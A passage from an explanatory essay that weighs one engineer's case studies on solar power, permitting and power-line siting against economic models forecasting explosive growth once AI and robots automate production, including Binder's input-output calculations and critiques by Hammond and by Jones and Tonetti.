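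The reason is mostly the wait to connect new generation to the American grid, which Fierce Network's *Data centers eye solar for energy independence* puts at five years or more, up from less than two a decade ago. Vernon had complained about the same delay. The gas engines also share some qualities he likes in solar panels, since factories make them in standard units and developers can keep adding more.

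Off-grid solar is working at a smaller scale. Fierce Network reports that the data-centre company Crusoe ran a site on solar panels and batteries for seven months with 99.2% availability, or about 41 hours without service, and is expanding it from 4 computing modules to 24. pv magazine's *Off-grid and on-site* (2026) describes another solar and battery system for a data centre in the Nevada desert, owned by a cryptocurrency-mining company.

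Cost explains part of gas's lead. S&P Global (2026) compared two ways of powering a hypothetical 627-megawatt data centre from 2028. A gas plant costs $2,293 per kilowatt, or about $1.4 billion. The alternative needs 2,705 megawatts of solar panels at $1,118 per kilowatt, or about $3 billion before batteries. Unlike the solar plant, the gas plant also has fuel costs once it is running.

Vernon's cheap arrays would change that comparison. If flat panels yield a third less than panels that follow the sun, the site would need 50% more of them. At $300 to $350 per kilowatt, they would cost very roughly $1.3 billion, close to the price of the gas plant. The developer would still have to pay for batteries, and for the inverters and transformers that Vernon's price leaves out. Nobody has yet shown that a developer can build gigawatts of solar at that price in the United States.

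Keeping some gas engines as backup avoids most of the winter problem. *AI Data Centers Need Pioneers* (2025) proposes getting about 90% of the energy from solar panels. A modelling study covered in North American Clean Energy's *Off-Grid Solution to the Hyperscalers Power Crunch* found that such a system would take 12 to 18 months to build and cost $23 more per megawatt-hour than gas alone, or about $200 million a year for one gigawatt of continuous power. OpenAI's off-grid sites in Texas and New Mexico have over $150 billion of contracted spending for 2.7 gigawatts, or about $55 billion per gigawatt. A developer spending that much can easily afford the extra cost of solar, and will probably choose whichever power source is ready first.

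### Hours of testing, months of waiting

Going off the grid avoids the connection queue but not the rest of the paperwork. When Vernon built his 100-kilowatt test array, construction took a few weeks of the six-month project. The electrical code was written for solar arrays with grid-connection equipment, and he had to buy some discontinued parts on eBay to comply without it.

In the manufacturing essay, Vernon compares regulatory delay to slow delivery of parts. He says safety certification tests often take hours, while approval takes months or years. Agencies could therefore cut much of the wait without changing the tests. He suggests automatic approval for designs that meet set rules, more self-certification, or faster decisions.

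These waits would hold back more progress if engineers could revise products faster, as he hopes. A machine that gets 5% better every six months improves by about 10% a year. If each version also had to spend a year in approval before work on the next could start, the machine would improve by a little over 3% a year. The slowdown would be smaller for a firm with several versions under review at once.

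The worst case Vernon gives is the Federal Aviation Administration's effective ban on flying drones beyond the operator's sight, which he says the agency is correcting only slowly, through waivers and new rules. The eight-mile delivery flight in his phone-case example depends on permission to fly that way. But the ban exists because a drone that its operator can't see may hit an aircraft or fall on someone, and lifting it safely takes evidence that drones can avoid both.

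Nuclear power also shows why some reviews are slow. Vernon describes a start-up's chief executive who thought the company's spent fuel was far safer to hold than two nuclear engineers calculated. One engineer found that the dose would be fatal in 90 seconds, and the other found that it would be fatal in 85 milliseconds. Months of review are worthwhile if they catch such an error. The AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) objects to loosening nuclear oversight for the sake of AI, and this example supports its caution. Self-certification would be risky here too, because it removes the outsider who might catch the mistake.

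Environmental reviews can protect people who have no part in the deal. Hundreds of gas engines pollute the air whether or not they connect to the grid, and a wildlife survey may have to cover a whole breeding season. Vernon calls environmental reviews and permits "mostly dead time". That is fair when an application sits unread, and cutting the wait, as he proposes, would not reduce safety. His remedy works less well when the months go into collecting evidence or hearing objections.

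Local opposition has also delayed $64 billion of data-centre projects, according to *Off-Grid Data Centers* (2026), a report by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke. Heatmap describes a proposal from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, to let off-grid utilities sell power without permission from economic regulators. That would spare developers one set of hearings but wouldn't reduce local opposition.

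### Power lines and landowners

Vernon is more sympathetic to people who object to power lines. Vernon (2022), in *The Nuts and Bolts of Siting and Building Power Lines*, explains that a farmer gets one payment and then has to steer machinery around the towers for life. Tall equipment can draw an electric arc from the wires, and nearby fences can pick up a charge. Farmers readily accept wind turbines, which are much taller, because the developers negotiate and pay well.

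Vernon's main example is Grain Belt, a planned power line from Kansas to Indiana. By 2022 its developers said they had signed up 1,200 of the 1,700 landowners on the route. Many of the others were holding out for more money or a different route, and some refused outright. Eminent domain, the legal power to take land in exchange for payment, can double or triple the cost of acquiring land. During the dispute, solar panels, batteries and gas got cheaper in the places the line was meant to supply, which removed much of the reason for building it.

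A rival project, SOO Green, planned to bury its cable beside a railway, where it needed a strip only five feet wide. Moving electricity that way would cost almost twice as much as on Grain Belt, but far fewer people had reason to object. SOO Green then got stuck in the grid operator's queue. A later paper, *How Grid Projects Get Stuck* (2024), supports Vernon's reading of the landowners. It found that people along a route carry the burdens but get few direct benefits, and that their most common request was to bury the line.

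The Roosevelt Project's *Crossed Wires* (2024) reports that power lines crossing several states often take a decade or more to get their final permits. An economy growing 30% a year would be almost 14 times as large after ten years. Vernon also expects people to resist the seizure of their property more as they get richer, because they can afford lawyers and want their utilities underground. If he is right, rapid growth would make long power lines harder to approve while demand for electricity was rising quickly. He would rather run new lines along highways and railways and convert existing lines to direct current, which can double or triple their capacity. He would also generate more power near the people who use it.

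## Forecasts of explosive growth and their critics

Vernon starts with individual industries and works upwards, while people who forecast explosive growth (about 30% a year) start with the whole economy and ask how fast it could grow once machines do all the work. Today a factory owner gains little from buying more machines than people can run. If AI and robots replace the workers, factories can also produce the labor force, and the owner can reinvest the output in more robots, computers, factories and power plants.

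Suppose $100 of this equipment makes $40 of new equipment each year, after covering materials and wear. If the owners reinvest all of that output, the stock grows 40% a year and doubles in about two years. If they consume half of it, the stock grows 20% a year and doubles in just under four.

### How fast robots could multiply

Tom Davidson restated this argument in terms of growth economics in a 2021 report for the funder Open Philanthropy. Growth models normally assume that investment can't increase the number of workers, and Davidson asked what happens if AI changes that. Carl Shulman, an AI risk researcher, made a similar case to a wider audience in a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel.

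In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, a review for Epoch AI, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) gave three reasons to expect faster growth. First, if the workforce can grow along with output, doubling all the inputs can more than double production, because the extra workers include researchers who improve the technology. Second, the number of AI workers could rise very quickly. Third, automating many tasks in a short period would by itself raise output a great deal. After weighing nine objections, they found explosive growth plausible but thought high confidence unwarranted. The questions they left open included regulation and physical bottlenecks.

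Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note that Davidson wrote with Rose Hadshar, describes three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, perhaps by watching through their phones and advising them. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that workers could become about twice as productive and organisations three times as productive, and that office workers moving into manual jobs could double the workforce. Together, these gains would raise physical output about tenfold. Like Vernon's gain from keeping machines busy, this increase can happen only once. The estimate also leaves out the extra machines and materials that so many faster workers would need.

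Robots replace human workers in the second stage. US manufacturing produces about half the value of its own equipment and buildings each year, so it would take about two years to pay for a second set. Working at night and better management by AI could cut this to a year or less. As a check, the authors consider a $100,000 humanoid robot that does $240,000 worth of work a year. It would repay its price in five months, but building new factories that quickly would be so expensive that they return to an estimate of about a year. They expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before learning doubles the growth rate.

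The third stage is nanotechnology, with machines small enough to copy themselves in days or weeks. The evidence for that speed is that fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. This shows that complicated things can reproduce quickly, but not that machines capable of building a chip factory could, so this stage is much more speculative than the one before it.

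### Binder's input-output model

Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), estimates the second stage in much more detail. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026) uses 2017 government tables that show what each US industry buys from every other and what equipment and buildings it holds. The economist Wassily Leontief developed such tables in the 1930s, and John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest growth they allow.

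The full version has 398 sectors. Let *x* be the list of their outputs, *A* the materials each uses per dollar of output, *D* the equipment each wears out and *K* the equipment each needs. If nobody consumes anything, the maximum growth rate is the largest *g* for which some mix of industries satisfies

x − Ax − Dx = gKx

The left side is what remains after materials and wear. The right side is the new equipment that every industry needs to grow at rate *g*.

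If labour cost nothing, *g* would be 0.61 a year. The cost of robots and computing lowers it only to 0.56, because they are cheap compared with the work they do. A $30,000 robot that replaces labour at $30 an hour pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of running continuously. When *g* is 0.56, output grows about 75% a year and doubles in 15 months. Running all equipment around the clock raises *g* to 0.79, and output then doubles in under 11 months. Binder finds that output still doubles in well under two years once construction delays are included, and in about 20 months if people consume half of it.

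These figures measure physical output, and Binder does not convert them into GDP. The prices of machine-made goods would collapse in such an economy, so GDP could grow much more slowly than the number of machines. A yearly doubling in this model is therefore not quite comparable to 30% growth in world output, though it sounds far stronger.

The present economy also makes too many consumer goods and too few machines for rapid growth. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, Binder models the shift toward machines with a coarser set of 71 sectors. An imaginary planner invests for the fastest growth while keeping consumption at today's level. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months because those sectors start small. Energy grows the slowest of the important sectors, because it is already large and power plants need a lot of equipment. At current rates of machine use, energy output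 doubles after 4.3 years, quadruples after 6.2 and reaches eight times its starting level after 7.7. Growth averages about 17% a year during the first doubling, well short of 30%, and about 44% during the second.

Around-the-clock operation shortens the first doubling to 2.4 years, but realistic construction times lengthen it to about four. The result also depends on how much people save. With 30% of output going into investment and an average delay of one year before new equipment starts operating, the first doubling takes 6.7 years.

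Binder's model needs more than 20 million robots by about the fourth year. He compares this with a 2025 estimate by Epoch AI, based on the supply of robot parts, that makers could plausibly produce 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand rose very sharply.

The energy source affects growth more than robots do. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* estimates that switching from today's energy sources to today's solar farms would cut an economy's maximum growth rate from 1.15 to 0.48, lengthening the doubling time from about 7 months to 17. Both rates assume factories that no longer need offices or other facilities for human staff. Binder then designs a solar system that uses as little material as possible and is intended to last one year instead of 25. In theory, it could double in about 16 days, including storage and 1,000 kilometres of transmission. The design assumes decades of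 further engineering, and some of its components aren't yet in large-scale production.

The model assumes that AI and robots can already do every job in the supply chain, which Binder says current systems are not close to doing. Its planner also never misjudges demand, runs out of credit or waits for a permit, so the calculation shows what the machines could do if people organised everything around growth. Binder discusses regulation outside the model. He expects it to slow the build-out but not to stop it, because a state or country that refuses the robots will see its neighbours get rich and powerful with them.

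### Diminishing returns and missing customers

Samuel Hammond had criticised the earlier growth models in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023). In these models, once AI replaces labour, output depends on equipment raised to a power α. If α is 1, doubling the equipment doubles output. If α is 0.9, each doubling raises output by only 87%, and growth eventually fades. If α is above 1, growth accelerates without limit. Hammond doesn't trust a forecast that changes so much with the value of α.

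Erdil and Besiroglu answered that research makes up the difference. Using an estimate of 0.32 for the return on research, they found that growth still accelerates with α as low as 0.68. Hammond doubts that this estimate would hold once AI researchers became abundant, and cites evidence that research productivity in the United States halves every 13 years.

Binder's calculation avoids this dispute because it assumes no research. But it assumes that twice as much of every input gives twice the output (α = 1). Natural resources are the obvious exception. Binder replies that mining is only about 1% of output, so even a large rise in its cost would do little to slow growth. He concedes that cheap oil would run out once the economy had grown severalfold.

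Hammond's other main objection is that if the owners of machines spent all their income on more machines, production would outrun consumption and profits would collapse. Binder thinks companies and countries would reinvest anyway to keep up with their rivals. An arms race could continue without consumer demand, but an ordinary investment boom depends on it, and the model can't show which of these the future would resemble. Hammond expects AI to produce a period of faster growth that later levels off, and struggles to imagine sustained growth of 30% a year.

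### Tasks that stay slow

In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) formalize the bottleneck argument. They treat production as a set of tasks that are all essential, so that a huge amount of one can't make up for a shortage of another. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how far tasks can replace each other. Tasks combine in fixed proportions when σ is zero and all remain essential when it is below 1, and Jones and Tonetti set it at 0.3.

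If machines became infinitely good at tasks that account for a share *s* of spending, and nothing else changed, output would be multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of GDP, so infinitely productive software would raise output by about 1%. The authors put all cognitive work at a third of GDP, and making it infinitely productive would raise output by less than 20%.

The phrase "nothing else changed" is important because it means the same number of people stay on the remaining tasks. With 95% of tasks perfectly automated, the formula gives an increase of about 3.6 times. For the same case, Binder gets twentyfold growth, because workers freed from nineteen tasks can all move to the twentieth. He is right that people would move, but retraining an accountant as an electrician takes years.

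Jones and Tonetti's full simulation does let workers move, and growth there is slow because machines take over tasks gradually. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth is near 10% by 2040, or 13% in a newer run that Jones (2026) presented in May in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. In the March version of this fast case, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. No real economy can have infinite income, but the result means that growth in the critics' own model passes 30% within a few decades if automation is fast and complete.

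The measurements behind the simulation are fragile. The authors used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate how many tasks had been automated since 1950, and they call this estimate a "heroic measurement". They find that machines improve at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improve at theirs. If automation has proceeded at half the rate ChatGPT reported, that lower bound falls to 0.1 percentage points.

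The blog Bayesian Investor published a reply in July 2026. Its author expects at least 30% growth by 2040 and traces the whole disagreement to when general-purpose robots will arrive, which he puts at around 2030. Once no essential task needs a human, he argues, σ will stop mattering and only things like energy will limit growth. His evidence is mainly the rapid growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR. Those tasks largely involve software, and he asserts without evidence that the trend extends to physical work. Jones and Tonetti's examples of jobs that may need people for decades include rewiring a renovated building, where a robot must find out what is behind the wall.

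Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of its effects will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on easily checked work and on open-ended work. Binder replies to such arguments that slow adoption only delays explosive growth, and that AI workers will spread more like newly arrived skilled labourers than like cars or trains. He points out that people took up generative AI faster than the personal computer or the internet. But individuals can start using a chatbot much faster than a company can reorganise its work around one, which may take years.

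### Which side Vernon's cases support

Vernon hasn't answered any of these authors, so the comparisons here are inferences from his essays and not his own positions.

Vernon considers skilled labour the scarcest input, and the forecasters assume that AI will supply it. If they are right, most of the obstacles he found in machine shops and mould-making would disappear. In Binder's tables, a fully automated machine shop could replace all its equipment with about 19 days of output, so such shops would hardly limit growth. This supports the forecasters' case, provided that AI learns welding and toolmaking as well as programming.

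Vernon is more cautious about the robots themselves, because carmakers took a decade or two to reach the output he thinks robot makers would need. Binder's model reaches that output in a few years by redirecting the machinery and metals industries. Which timeline is more realistic depends on whether a surge in demand can shorten the time it takes to build a new industry. The memory-chip shortage suggests that it may not, although the economy in Binder's model would have plenty of the skilled trade workers that Micron lacked.

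Vernon may help the forecasters most on power supply. Solar farms of today's design take about 1.6 years to produce enough to replace themselves, which makes them the tightest constraint in Binder's electrified economy. Vernon's flat panels would cost less than a third as much per kilowatt. Assuming that they yield a third less electricity and that price is a fair guide to the materials and machines involved, the replacement time would fall to roughly eight months if somebody builds them at his price.

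Vernon thinks few firms manage to reorganise around a new technology, which fits better with the view of Kapoor and his co-authors. Binder compares AI workers with skilled labourers, on the assumption that they can fit into firms without any reorganisation, whereas Vernon thinks firms have to change before the speed of AI agents helps much. He expects start-ups to find this easier, so growth could still be fast if new firms can get machines and buildings quickly.

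Waiting for permits and grid connections also favours the critics, and a rough calculation shows how much. Suppose that all new equipment waits *t* years before it produces anything. If it would have grown at rate *a* without the wait, the actual rate *g* solves g = a × e^(−gt). Taking Binder's around-the-clock rate of 0.79 for *a*, or half of that if people consume half of the output, annual growth would be:

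| Average wait | All output reinvested | Half reinvested |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120% | 48% |
| 1 year | 63% | 34% |
| 2 years | 45% | 28% |
| 5 years | 27% | 18% |

A two-year wait is enough to bring growth below 30% if people consume half of what the economy makes. A five-year wait, which is typical for connecting new power plants to the American grid, does so even if people consume nothing.

The table overstates the effect of approvals in two ways. A company spends little money before its permit arrives and can apply early for plants it will need later, whereas a half-built factory ties up equipment until it is finished. Investors also avoid the slowest routes, as data-centre developers did when they bought gas engines instead of waiting for the grid. Binder would add that investors can move to another state or country. Delays would hold growth down as much as the table suggests only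 if they affected most investment in most places at once. Vernon's examples are nearly all American, so they don't show whether that would happen.
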